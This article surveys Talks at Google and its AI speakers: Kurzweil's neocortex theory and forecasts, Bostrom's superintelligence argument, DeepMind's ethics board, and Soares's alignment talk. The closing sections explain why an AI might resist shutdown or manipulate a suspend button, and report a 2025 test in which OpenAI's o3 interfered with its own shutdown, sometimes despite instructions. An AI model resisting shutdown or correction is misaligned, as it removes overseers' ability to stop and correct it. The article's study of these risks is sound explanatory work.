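# Talks at Google and its speakers on artificial intelligence and AI risk

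## How Talks at Google works and how many people it reaches

Talks at Google is a speaker series that Google employees run in the company's offices and publish on YouTube. Most guests have something new to promote, such as a novel, a cookbook, a film or a Broadway show, and few work with computers. A few have spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), including the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2012 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, did so in 2017.

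Much of what these speakers discussed concerns superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its operators intend. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and Bostrom, Soares and Tegmark all count badly aligned superintelligence as one.

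How much an invitation to any of these people shows about what Google thought about AI depends on who at Google issued it and who could have stopped it.

### From Authors@Google to Talks at Google

Google's own posts date the start of the series to either 2005 or 2006. Choung (2011), one of the volunteers who ran the talks, wrote in *1000 @Google Talks videos now on YouTube* that it began in the autumn of 2005, with the writers Malcolm Gladwell and James Surowiecki as the first guests. Leoni (2017), the managing editor of Google's company blog, wrote in *Talks at Google* that it began in 2006 and that the first speakers were Google employees. A member of the founding group, in a post for Google about its video-call software, recalled that it began in 2005 with a few events a year at the headquarters in Mountain View, California. Informal visits in late 2005 probably became a regular programme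 during 2006, though nobody at Google seems to have publicly reconciled the two dates.

Talks at Google was originally called Authors@Google, and its guests came to discuss their latest books. At the same time, Google ran a second series called Google TechTalks, which covered science, engineering, business, law and medicine. UCLA's *Google Speaker Series on video* lists the two separately, so a recording labelled TechTalks is not part of Talks at Google. Dialogues, a newer set of interviews on Google's blog, is also a separate programme and includes *Walter Isaacson on curiosity and creativity in the AI age* (2026).

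vidIQ, a company that sells tools to video makers, dates the YouTube channel to 19 December 2006 in *Talks at Google YouTube Channel Stats*. Opaterny (2007) announced in *Authors@Google* that the talks had spread to seven US offices, London and Dublin by April 2007. The equipment spread more slowly. When the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke at the new Boston office in 2008, an employee brought the video-conference kit from New York, and the volunteers seated Chomsky in a café and unplugged the refrigerators to stop their hum.

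By March 2011, when the team uploaded its 1,000th video, it had renamed the series from Authors@Google to @Google Talks because musicians, chefs and presidential candidates were coming as well as authors. That year it streamed a talk live to the public for the first time, with the novelist George R.R. Martin, and people in more than 25 Google offices watched. The old name remained in use for book talks. The description of Kurzweil's video credits "Authors at Google" (reproduced in Let's Play Index's *How to Create a Mind*), and the blog post Integral Options' *Nick Bostrom* (2014) reposted Bostrom's talk in September 2014 under the title Authors@Google.

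Talks at Google had held more than 4,000 events by June 2017, and Leoni put the rate then at about 12 a week. The average over eleven years was roughly seven a week, so the series was running well above that when Soares and Tegmark spoke, and it hosted several hundred guests that year.

### How a guest gets invited

Staff anywhere in Google suggest guests, a small team approves the names, and whoever suggested the guest then usually organises the visit. The fullest outside account of this process is the Wall Street Journal's *Google vs. Google*, a May 2018 article that PETA (2018) reprinted alongside a podcast episode. In one example from the article, a software engineer named Lucas Freitas, acting on behalf of an employee group called Googlers for Animals, wrote to an animal-rights organisation months before a planned talk.

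A volunteer host introduces or interviews the guest, as Boris Debic did for Kurzweil. Hosts come from offices around the world and do this unpaid, on top of their regular work. Any employee may attend, and many recordings end with questions from staff in the audience. Google first filmed talks for its employees, and only later for the public. McCurley (2007) explained in *Videos of talks* that Google taped most talks, technical and general, so that people at other sites or with a clashing meeting could watch later.

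It is not entirely clear how much of the series reaches the public. Google states on a standing blog page that the team records all the talks and puts them on YouTube, but it writes in the channel's description that the team will "often record and release these talks publicly". The numbers fit the second description better. Twelve events a week from mid-2017 would have brought the total close to 9,000 by the spring of 2025, when the channel held about 5,650 videos. Either the pace of events fell considerably or a large share of them never went online, and quite possibly both.

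The channel also carries a disclaimer that guests' opinions do not necessarily represent Google's. Most companies would print something similar, so the disclaimer proves little by itself, but it is consistent with how the series recruits its guests.

### Disputed invitations

Talks need approval from a small team, which has sometimes had to consider controversial speakers. In 2017 Dan Hackney, an engineer, proposed a talk by Alex Epstein, an author critical of the renewable-energy movement. Staff argued over the proposal, as Hackney had expected, but Epstein spoke that August without incident. At the time, Hackney took this as a sign that the company would allow controversial ideas.

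Ingrid Newkirk, the president of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), had a talk cancelled. She had spoken at Google six years earlier and was due to return on 18 January 2018 to argue that animals can suffer prejudice just as people can. Members of another employee group, the Black Googler Network, opposed the talk and called the comparison offensive to people who face racism. Newkirk learned of the cancellation in the car park about an hour before the start, when the auditorium was already filling.

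Who took that decision remains in dispute. According to the article that PETA reprinted, a Google spokeswoman said a single volunteer on the series had acted "unilaterally". Freitas, the host, had texted PETA that "Google's really high ups" were responsible. Freitas may not have known, and Google had an obvious interest in keeping its executives out of the story. If Google's version is true, one volunteer could cancel a long-planned event without asking anyone senior, which would mean that the volunteers effectively run the programme.

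A second dispute followed eight days later. Business Insider's *Google is 'pausing' an internal talks series because of uninvited guests* (2018) cited a person familiar with the matter who said Google had suspended the series for logistical reasons, chiefly because a speaker had brought people who caused trouble on campus. The same day, Antonio García Martínez, who wrote a memoir about working at Facebook, said Google had cancelled his talk on online advertising. He blamed a passage about women in Silicon Valley in his book. The two explanations are compatible, since a general pause would have included his talk regardless of the book.

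The series later resumed, and Google set up a group of employees to review speakers in advance and issued guidelines on acceptable content. The spokeswoman said the guidelines would rule out the talk Newkirk had planned, and she described the affair as a failure to vet speakers properly.

Two talks cancelled at Google in 2022 were planned outside the Talks at Google programme. Quartz's *Google scrapped a talk on caste bias* reports that Thenmozhi Soundararajan, who campaigns against caste discrimination, was to address an internal Google News event. The author Rajiv Malhotra had an invitation from the employee group Hindus@Google, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, and the organisers cancelled his talk on 10 November, the day before it was due. The cancellations matter for Talks at Google because within a week the company introduced rules for all outside speakers at its offices, according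 to Cyprus Mail's *Google sets rules for HQ guest speakers after row over Indian historian* (2022), a Reuters report. An employee must now submit a proposal at least 12 weeks ahead, a review team drawn from several departments must approve it, and the employee may not contact the guest before hearing back. The policy also asks staff to consider whether the visit has a business reason.

*Google Approved Speakers*, a page by Engage, an agency that books speakers for Google teams, quotes further restrictions. Reviewers turn down politicians, journalists and public officials unless the visit relates to the requesting team's core work, and they are unlikely to accept anyone with a history of commenting on "sensitive political or geopolitical topics". That clause might now apply to a campaigner for AI regulation, depending on how the reviewers read it.

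None of the disputes within the series concerned AI, and all four AI talks took place before the 2018 review group existed. It is uncertain how strictly anyone vetted guests before then. There was some check, since Hackney had to propose Epstein and expected resistance, but Google's verdict on the Newkirk affair suggests it was light. The most likely explanation for an invitation between 2012 and 2017 is that an employee wanted to hear the guest and nobody with a say in the decision objected.

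### The size of the audience

On 5 May 2025 vidIQ counted 2.37 million subscribers to the channel and 310.19 million views across its videos. By September 2025 the channel had 2.39 million subscribers. These totals are large for recordings of office events, but the channel has a very large back catalogue. In early 2025 it drew around 20,000 views a day, or about three or four per video, and the team was adding only one or two videos a week. vidIQ estimated the channel's possible earnings at under $3,000 a month, which is too little to be Google's reason for running it.

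Of the four AI talks, only Kurzweil's has a dated view count available, so it stands in for the other three. View counts are also missing for the channel's most watched talks. Choung named a visit by the comedian Conan O'Brien as the most viral video up to 2011 but gave no figure. The table compares Kurzweil's count with the channel's average, the early views of some new uploads, and the YouTube total for Bostrom's 2015 TED talk. The TED figure comes from Glasp's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, and the figures for new uploads come from Upcarta's *Dr. Judith Joseph*, a listing of the channel's videos.

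| Video | Views on YouTube | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil at Google, 2012 | 242,673 | September 2025 | Let's Play Index |
| Bostrom at TED, 2015 | 2.7 million | June 2026 | Glasp |
| Average video on the Google channel | about 55,000 | May 2025 | calculated from vidIQ |
| Five new talks on the Google channel, after a week to a month | 1,400 to 13,000 | 2025 | Upcarta |

Kurzweil's talk has had more than four times as many views as the channel's average video. The typical video probably gets fewer views than that average, because a few celebrity visits can raise it a lot. Bostrom's TED talk has had about eleven times as many views as Kurzweil's Google talk, though the ratio is rough because the speakers differ and the counts are nine months apart. Even so, someone who came across Bostrom's argument on YouTube is more likely to have found it through TED than through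 Google, unless his Google talk had far more views than Kurzweil's.

The series also has a podcast, which had reached episode 532 by 11 March 2025 and was appearing about twice a week. Some episodes are old talks, including one from March 2025 that first came out in April 2020, according to the podcast directory Metacast. The directory gives no listening figures, so it is unclear how much the podcast adds to the YouTube audience.

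A view count also leaves out the staff who watched in the room or by video link from another office, the audience for whom the volunteers arranged the talk. It doesn't measure how long people watched either, so a viewer who gave up early on Kurzweil's 79-minute video counts the same as one who stayed to the end.

Influence is even harder to measure. Google had about 80,000 employees in 2018, including many of the people building its AI systems. If a few dozen of them heard Bostrom or Soares in person, that might have affected AI research more than a quarter of a million anonymous views, or it might not have affected their work at all. Google's posts about the series give the number of talks and offices but no attendance figures, so even the size of the in-person audience is a guess.

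## Ray Kurzweil in 2012: a guest speaker who joined Google

Ray Kurzweil became known as an inventor. He developed early software that could read print in any ordinary typeface and a machine that read books aloud to blind people, and he later worked on speech recognition. He also wrote books forecasting the course of technology. In late 2012 he spoke at Google about the newest, *How to Create a Mind*, and within weeks he announced that he was joining the company.

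The exact date of the talk is uncertain, as Talks at Google (2012) dates the recording only to November 2012. The book went on sale on 13 November, and Kurzweil was promoting it heavily at the time. WBUR (2012), a Boston public radio station, had him on air at the end of November and advertised his appearance at a local theatre on 4 December. Boris Debic hosted the Google visit, which appears to have been part of a book tour.

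### How the book explains thought

Kurzweil's subject is the neocortex, the part of the brain that evolved with mammals and that he says makes up 80% of the human brain. He summarised his theory in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, a Fortune magazine interview with O'Keefe (2013). He said the whole neocortex runs a single algorithm. Its basic unit is a module of roughly 100 neurons, and a person has about 300 million modules, or some 30 billion neurons. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy in which the output of one becomes an input to another.

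When someone reads the word PEAR, some modules at the bottom of the hierarchy respond to simple strokes, such as an upright line or a curve. A module one level up has learned that an upright line with a loop at its upper right makes a P, and it fires when enough of those strokes arrive together. Other modules do the same for E, A and R. A module above them stores the four letters in order and fires for the whole word.

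Signals also travel downwards. After the system recognizes P, E and A, the module for PEAR signals to the module for R that an R is likely, so that it will accept even a smudged R. The module for PEAK sends a similar signal to the module for K. Many modules store the same pattern, so the system can recognize it in different handwriting or with a missing stroke.

Ideas work the same way in Kurzweil's account. The word PEAR, the taste of a pear and the sight of one on a table can all feed a module for the fruit, and that module can feed others for a still life or a joke. In an article drawn from the book, he described the special talent of mammals as representing an arrangement of parts with a symbol, then using that symbol as a part in something more elaborate.

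The design looks easy to copy because it uses a single algorithm. If the neocortex repeats one small circuit 300 million times, engineers need to understand that circuit and how the copies connect, rather than decipher each region of the brain separately. Kurzweil admitted to O'Keefe that this idea ran against the spirit of much neuroscience.

He also thought he had already built something similar. Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013) recounts that a team he led in the 1980s and 1990s developed speech software based on hierarchical hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model infers something that cannot be observed directly, such as the sounds a speaker intended, by calculating which sequence of sounds most probably produced a noisy recording. In the hierarchical version, sounds make up words and words make up phrases.

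An artificial neocortex would have some advantages over a biological one. Electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, and their contents can be backed up or copied to another machine. An artificial neocortex also wouldn't be limited to 300 million modules. Kurzweil imagined a person borrowing a billion or 10 billion of them from a data centre for a few seconds to solve a hard problem.

### From faster computers to human-level AI by 2029

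Kurzweil told O'Keefe that he had "consistently said 2029" for a working artificial brain. He bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the power of information technology grows exponentially and will continue to do so. He had made much the same case at Google in *Ray Kurzweil on The Web Within Us*, an Authors@Google talk from 1 July 2009. According to the talk's listing (Kurzweil, 2009), the price-performance of computing was doubling about every year, so the hardware for human-level AI would arrive well before 2030. Brain scanning was improving too, and he expected it to supply many of the ideas for the software.

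If computing per dollar doubles every year, it grows about 131,000-fold in the 17 years from 2012 to 2029, but only about 360-fold if it doubles every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip. Neither figure includes the software. Kurzweil also needed knowledge of the brain to keep pace with the growth in computing.

He expected people to benefit directly. He told O'Keefe that in the 2030s, devices the size of blood cells would enter the brain and connect the neocortex wirelessly to computers elsewhere. He predicts that the Singularity, his term for a time when machine intelligence changes human life beyond recognition, will follow in 2045. By then, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, people will be able to multiply their intelligence millions of times. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* describes the Singularity as the result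 of accelerating advances that feed back on one another until they produce an intelligence people cannot conceive of.

The listing for the 2009 talk says that these technologies pose considerable threats, but it has far more words about living forever and merging with machines. Bostrom put the threats first when he spoke at Google two years after Kurzweil's second visit.

### Objections to the theory

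The book carried praise from several prominent AI researchers, including Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Dileep George, who had built hierarchical models of the neocortex. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are weak evidence, though George's suggests that at least one specialist took the general approach seriously.

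Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, criticized Kurzweil's account of the brain. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes at length from Koch's review in the journal Science of 15 February 2013. Koch accused Kurzweil of basic mistakes in anatomy, such as confusing the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, with the cortex. He also rejected the idea of a uniform module. He wrote that brains contain hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, each with its own shape, signals and active genes, and that elaborate rules govern how they connect. There is no single circuit to copy if that variety matters to how people think.

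Koch's other complaint is more relevant to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. He agreed that computing power and data about the brain were growing exponentially, but held that understanding "increases sublinearly", with each new batch of data adding less insight than the last. Basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had posed in 1962 were still open 50 years later. Koch seems to have had the stronger argument here, because Kurzweil's forecast depended on brain science producing a design on schedule, and a trend in scanner resolution is weak evidence that it would.

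The philosopher Colin McGinn criticised the theory on different grounds in The New York Review of Books. In a passage reprinted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, he noted how closely the "secret" of thought resembled the recognition machines that Kurzweil had spent a career building. McGinn's main charge was that Kurzweil committed the homunculus fallacy, which is to explain a mind by supposing that it contains smaller minds. He argued that neurons make it possible for a person to recognise a pear but do not recognise it themselves.

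Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that assemblies of neurons do recognise and read, even if nobody yet knows how. He suggested that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn replied that the comparison supported his own side, since birds fly and wings do not. McGinn may well be right about how to use the word "recognise", but his point does little to undermine Kurzweil's engineering, because a machine built on the theory could still read the word PEAR, whatever we call what its parts do.

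It does more to weaken what Kurzweil wrote about consciousness. According to the Prospect review, he held that once machines speak convincingly of their own experiences, they "will indeed constitute conscious persons". The reviewer objected that this would make a machine conscious simply because it had fooled someone. First Things, a religious journal, raised a related objection in *Kurzweil’s Phantasms*, saying that Kurzweil had overlooked the old distinction between a mental image, such as a picture of a triangle, and a concept.

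### Whether the talk led to the job

Kurzweil announced the new job himself in his online newsletter on 14 December 2012, and was to start on 17 December. In *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google*, Agence France-Presse (2012) quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, who praised Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" and his approach to solving problems. Bloomberg accurately called Kurzweil "a director of engineering", since others at Google had the same title. Some reports called him Google's director of engineering, which wrongly implied that he would run the whole department.

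The order of events could suggest that the talk got him the job. The Globe and Mail made a similar connection with the book in February 2013, when it joked that Google had offered Kurzweil a job as soon as the book was in the shops. *About The Author*, a page of press coverage on the book's website, includes the article.

The timing makes this unlikely, because the recording was published only two to six weeks before the announcement. In that time Google would have had to decide to hire Kurzweil and agree terms with him, and he would have had to decide to move from Boston to California for a full-time job. A company can act that fast, but it would be a quick decision for a 64-year-old with his own businesses and a book to promote.

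Kurzweil also had well-established ties to Google by then. He had spoken there in 2009, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Hires Ray Kurzweil as Director of Engineering* (2012) notes that Google had funded Singularity University, the educational organisation he co-founded. He also reportedly met Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in July 2012, about four months before the talk. Neither Agence France-Presse nor Search Engine Journal's opening account of the hiring mentions that meeting, so it is safer not to rely on it.

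Norvig's statement does not mention the talk or the book. The longer version in Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google* cites Kurzweil's research on character recognition, speech recognition and machine learning. The volunteers who ran the series also had no part in hiring engineers. The job most likely grew out of the older relationship, though the talk might have helped settle a decision that people at Google were already close to making.

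Google also had an obvious commercial reason to hire him, which didn't depend on any opinion about the Singularity. Apple had put its voice assistant, Siri, on the iPhone, and Google was developing a rival, Google Now. Kurzweil told Speech Technology that he would work on getting computers to understand the meaning of ordinary language, and on using that to improve search and question answering. In 2008, he had predicted that search engines would start offering help before users asked a question.

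### Kurzweil at Google and the forecast since

A Digital Trends article in December 2012 asked whether Kurzweil would be a figurehead or a driving force. His team's public work was useful and fairly modest. The team contributed to Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails, and in 2018 it released Talk to Books, which answered questions with relevant sentences from a large library. Neither product required replicating the neocortex, and both fitted the plan he had described when he joined.

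By 2024 Kurzweil's title was Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, according to an MIT Technology Review speaker biography. Singularity University described the role as looking at the long-term implications of technology and society, which sounds more like writing his books than directing engineers.

Talks at Google reissued the 2012 recording as a podcast episode on 2 December 2022, when Kurzweil had worked at Google for almost ten years. He does not appear to have returned to the series to promote *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel he published in June 2024, though he spoke about it elsewhere.

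Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029, and the date looks much less eccentric than it did. According to the programme for *The Singularity is Nearer*, an MIT Technology Review conference session in September 2024, experts 25 years earlier had expected human-level AI to take a century. Some experts also failed to foresee advances that were much closer. The American Scholar reports that the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio, another of those who had praised Kurzweil's book, named one task as among the most intellectually challenging for a machine, a month before Google released a program that could do it.

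In the interview with O'Keefe, which Fortune published in January 2013, Kurzweil said that computers were already better than people at logic, but that people were still better at being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly. By the end of 2026, AI systems can joke and console well enough that many people seek out their company, and they can also do advanced mathematics and programming. By his own standard, Kurzweil's prediction could well come true up to three years early. People who require an AI to match experts in every kind of work have more reason to doubt the date.

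If the date holds, it will be for different reasons than Kurzweil gave. Engineers made most of this progress by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and hardly any by scanning brains. Koch could therefore be right about neuroscience even if Kurzweil is right about the year. Kurzweil does deserve credit for expecting computing power to matter so much. The New Republic's *The Prophet* describes how he and his peers anticipated neural networks decades before computers could run them at a useful size.

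His medical forecasts from the same months have been less accurate. He told the Telegraph in November 2012 that within 10 or 15 years people would be able to overcome cancer and heart disease and to stop and reverse ageing. Fourteen years later, doctors still cannot do any of these things.

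## Nick Bostrom in 2014 and Nate Soares in 2017: the case that advanced AI is dangerous

Talks at Google published Nick Bostrom's talk on 22 September 2014, the month his book *Superintelligence* came out in the United States. The host was Boris Debic, who had also hosted Kurzweil two years earlier. Bostrom was a philosophy professor at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute. He travelled abroad to lecture nearly every month, and *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015), mentions Google's headquarters as one of the stops.

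Bostrom and Kurzweil came from the same intellectual circles. In the 1990s Bostrom joined the transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He thought advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, provided people kept control of it.

### Bostrom's argument

Humans dominate other species because the human brain has a few capabilities that other animals lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. According to the talk's official description, which Integral Options reposted, humanity's fate would depend in the same way on machines that surpassed it in general intelligence.

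Bostrom thinks the change could come quickly, through what he calls an intelligence explosion. An AI that was good at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version would be even better at the research. *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a post from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, quotes him on how people usually picture intelligence, as a scale from the village idiot to Albert Einstein. Bostrom puts the two close together on a much longer scale, so an AI that reached the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

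The speed depends on how hard each improvement is. In the book, Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays constant, steady if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, and slowing if it rises faster than that. Koch had raised a similar problem for Kurzweil when he said that understanding of the brain grows more slowly than the data. The prediction of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on an assumption about difficulty that nobody could check in 2014.

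Bostrom argues that great intelligence does not always bring good aims, which makes a very fast change matter more. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips.

Some intermediate steps are useful for most goals, however different. More energy, materials and computing power help with nearly anything, and a system can't achieve its goal if someone has switched it off. Without assuming that machines will lust for power, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in its research agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, that "almost all goals can be better met with more resources", including resources that people currently use.

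Bostrom concludes that people must solve the control problem before they build such a system. Humanity's one advantage is that it moves first, by choosing the starting conditions of a "seed" AI that would then improve itself. Waiting to see how the machine behaves would be risky, because a system with harmful aims would have a reason to cooperate while people could still stop it.

The orthogonality thesis is probably the most secure step, but it implies only that a superintelligence could have a terrible goal and doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build one that does. Bostrom's argument also needs the claim that good goals are hard to specify, which Soares focused on in 2017.

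### DeepMind and its ethics board

Earlier in 2014, before Bostrom spoke, Google had bought DeepMind, a London company working towards the kind of AI he was describing. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything the human brain can. The New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) put Google's offer at $650 million.

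DeepMind's founders already took the danger seriously. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg bonded at a lecture on AI safety, according to an interview in Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. As conditions of the sale to Google, the founders required that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but would not accept these conditions.

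Google and DeepMind wrote the arrangement into a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's summary of a report in The Economist's magazine 1843, the board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015, almost eleven months after Bostrom's video appeared. The board met at SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. In October 2017 Gizmodo reported that the board's membership was still a mystery.

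That same month DeepMind launched a separate research unit. In the announcement, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control". Gizmodo named Bostrom among the unit's outside advisers. Part of Google was therefore taking advice from him three years after his talk, though the talk may have had nothing to do with it, since Hassabis's circle had known people in Bostrom's field since before Google bought DeepMind.

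According to Executive Functions, Hassabis pressed Google's leadership for an independent safety board from 2016 to 2019, which suggests that he did not think the original board was enough. The wider negotiations over DeepMind's independence ended in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

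The military condition doesn't seem to have lasted either. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, describes a deal that lets the US Department of War use Google's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Some people at Google shared Bostrom's worry in 2014, but the safeguards they negotiated were weaker in practice than their terms suggested.

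### Objections to Bostrom

Many AI researchers thought Bostrom was worrying far too early. Khatchadourian quotes one who compared the danger to "overpopulation on Mars", and notes that AI systems in 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Others complained that the fear distracted people from problems AI was already causing.

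The objection is stronger than the jokes make it sound. If nobody knows what an advanced AI will look like, people who do safety research decades ahead may solve the wrong problem when they could have been doing something useful.

Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that people tend to reduce any complex new idea to a familiar cliché, and Etzioni's remark is a fair example. Bostrom's fuller reply is that his argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. If it would be as consequential as he believes, a little work in advance is worth doing even if it is far off.

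Later events have also weakened the Mars comparison. By 2026 Hassabis was saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and AI systems were doing advanced mathematics. The worry about solving the wrong problem has held up better, since engineers did not build today's leading systems the way much early safety research assumed.

Larry Page, Google's chief executive when Bostrom spoke, had a more unusual objection. He seems to have accepted much of Bostrom's forecast but disputed whether the outcome would be bad. Metz and colleagues describe an argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015 in which Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best winning. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

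A reader made a related argument in the comments on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, writing that if AIs are conscious, a future full of them could be wonderful even if nobody had aligned them. Another commenter objected that conscious beings do not always do good. The reader agreed, but said that no other future is guaranteed to be good either. The argument fails if AIs are not conscious, because the future it describes would then be without conscious life.

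### Soares and the broom

Soares, then MIRI's director, gave his talk in early 2017. MIRI (2017) called it "probably the best general introduction" to its work on alignment in its May newsletter. MIRI also published a modified transcript as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

Soares argued that a program does what its code specifies, and that the danger is that the code specifies the wrong thing. He illustrated this with the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. He rejected the idea that an AI might come to resent its instructions and rebel.

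If Mickey had programmed the broom, he would have started with an objective function, the score that an AI system tries to maximize. His function would give 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom would predict the result of each available action and pick one with a high expected score.

At some point the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, so its expected score is 0.999. But the cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket would raise the probability to 99.95%, the expected score would rise to 0.9995. The function subtracts nothing for the extra work, so pouring has a higher expected score than stopping, and the same reasoning applies to the next bucket.

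Mickey himself cares about much more than the cauldron. Soares gave him minus 10 points for a flooded workshop, minus a million if someone dies and plus 0.2 if the result is funny. If the extra bucket adds a 1% chance of a flood, that risk lowers Mickey's score by 0.1 points on average, 200 times what the bucket gains. Subtracting a small amount from the broom's score for each bucket would stop the broom in this case, but Mickey would have to think of every other side effect too.

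Soares argued that the broom's goal is open-ended even though its score can never exceed 1, because the broom maximises a probability and can nearly always find some way to raise it slightly. People want such a machine not to try too hard, and he knew of no good way to write that as a formula.

### The suspend button

Mickey could try to switch the broom off, but under the original function, a broom that stops before the cauldron is full scores 0. A broom that can foresee this has an incentive to prevent the shutdown.

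Soares wanted a system with two objective functions, one for normal work and one for suspension, and he set three conditions for combining them. An operator must be able to switch from one function to the other, for instance by pressing a button. The system must have no incentive to influence which function is active. It must also have an incentive to keep its normal work from accidentally breaking the button.

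An obvious design gives the broom 1 point for being suspended when someone has pressed the button. If the broom has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron when left alone and a 99% chance of suspending itself properly when told to, its expected score is higher with the button pressed, so it has an incentive to get someone to press it. If filling the cauldron were the easier task, it would have an incentive to keep the button from being pressed.

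Soares examined a remedy that makes the broom indifferent between filling and suspending. The designer adds a correction to the suspension score. The correction is the best expected score from filling minus the best expected score from suspending, which here is 0.90 − 0.99, or −0.09.

| Objective function | Expected score, button not pressed | Expected score, button pressed | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
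| Only filling counts | 0.90 | 0 | Keep the button from being pressed |
| Suspension earns 1 point | 0.90 | 0.99 | Get the button pressed |
| Suspension earns 1 point, with correction | 0.90 | 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 | None |

The corrected broom meets the second condition but fails the third. Suppose the wire to the button is wearing out. The broom's expected score is 0.90 whether or not the button works, but the time needed to mend the wire would lower it to 0.899, so the broom does better by leaving the wire alone. Soares showed that the corrected function is equivalent to having the system assume there is zero probability of anyone pressing the button, which gives it no reason to maintain the button.

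Soares knew of no method that met all three conditions, and of only two papers that had made much progress. He had written one with three co-authors. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute had written the other, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so Google's researchers were already studying the problem when Soares spoke there.

### Why Soares expected alignment to be hard

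Soares (2017) rested the case for working on alignment on four propositions:

1. An AI system's goals and its abilities are independent of each other.
2. Most goals give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and stay in operation.
3. General-purpose AI is likely to improve greatly and quickly.
4. Aligning such a system with human interests looks difficult.

The first three are close to Bostrom's, with examples better suited to programmers. A robot sent to buy milk will take the safer road even if it has no fear of death, because it can't bring back the milk if the robot is destroyed on the way. To illustrate rapid progress, Soares told his Google audience that their company could buy a promising AI start-up and give it huge numbers of processors. A problem that had seemed ten years away might then need solving within one.

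Soares supported the fourth claim, that alignment is hard, mostly by comparing it with other kinds of engineering. Rockets explode more often than aeroplanes crash, because they operate under greater stress and small faults do more damage. Engineers can repair a space probe's software from the ground only if its antenna and update system still work, so those parts have to work first time. Computer security is hard because attackers search for weaknesses that would never cause trouble by accident, and a powerful AI would search through its options just as thoroughly. These comparisons make the difficulty plausible, but they can't establish how hard alignment is. Soares said his main reason was his experience of working on it.

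He also described an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a simple program to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The program instead turned the circuit's tracks into a radio, which picked up the signal from a nearby device. Although the program was not intelligent, it found a solution its designers had not imagined.

Soares pointed out that knowing what people want is different from having that as a goal. He was answering the common objection that a clever AI will understand what people mean, which he accepted was probably true. The distinction matters more now than in 2017, because current language models understand ordinary instructions very well.

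Those models are not much like the broom, because engineers train them instead of writing out their goals by hand. Soares's closest parallel to training was evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who want love, justice and good food, and who use contraception. He argued that training could similarly produce an AI whose goals match its designers' during training but diverge from them in new situations. This part of the talk probably applies best to today's systems.

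### Shutdown tests on real models

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would resist being shut down. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

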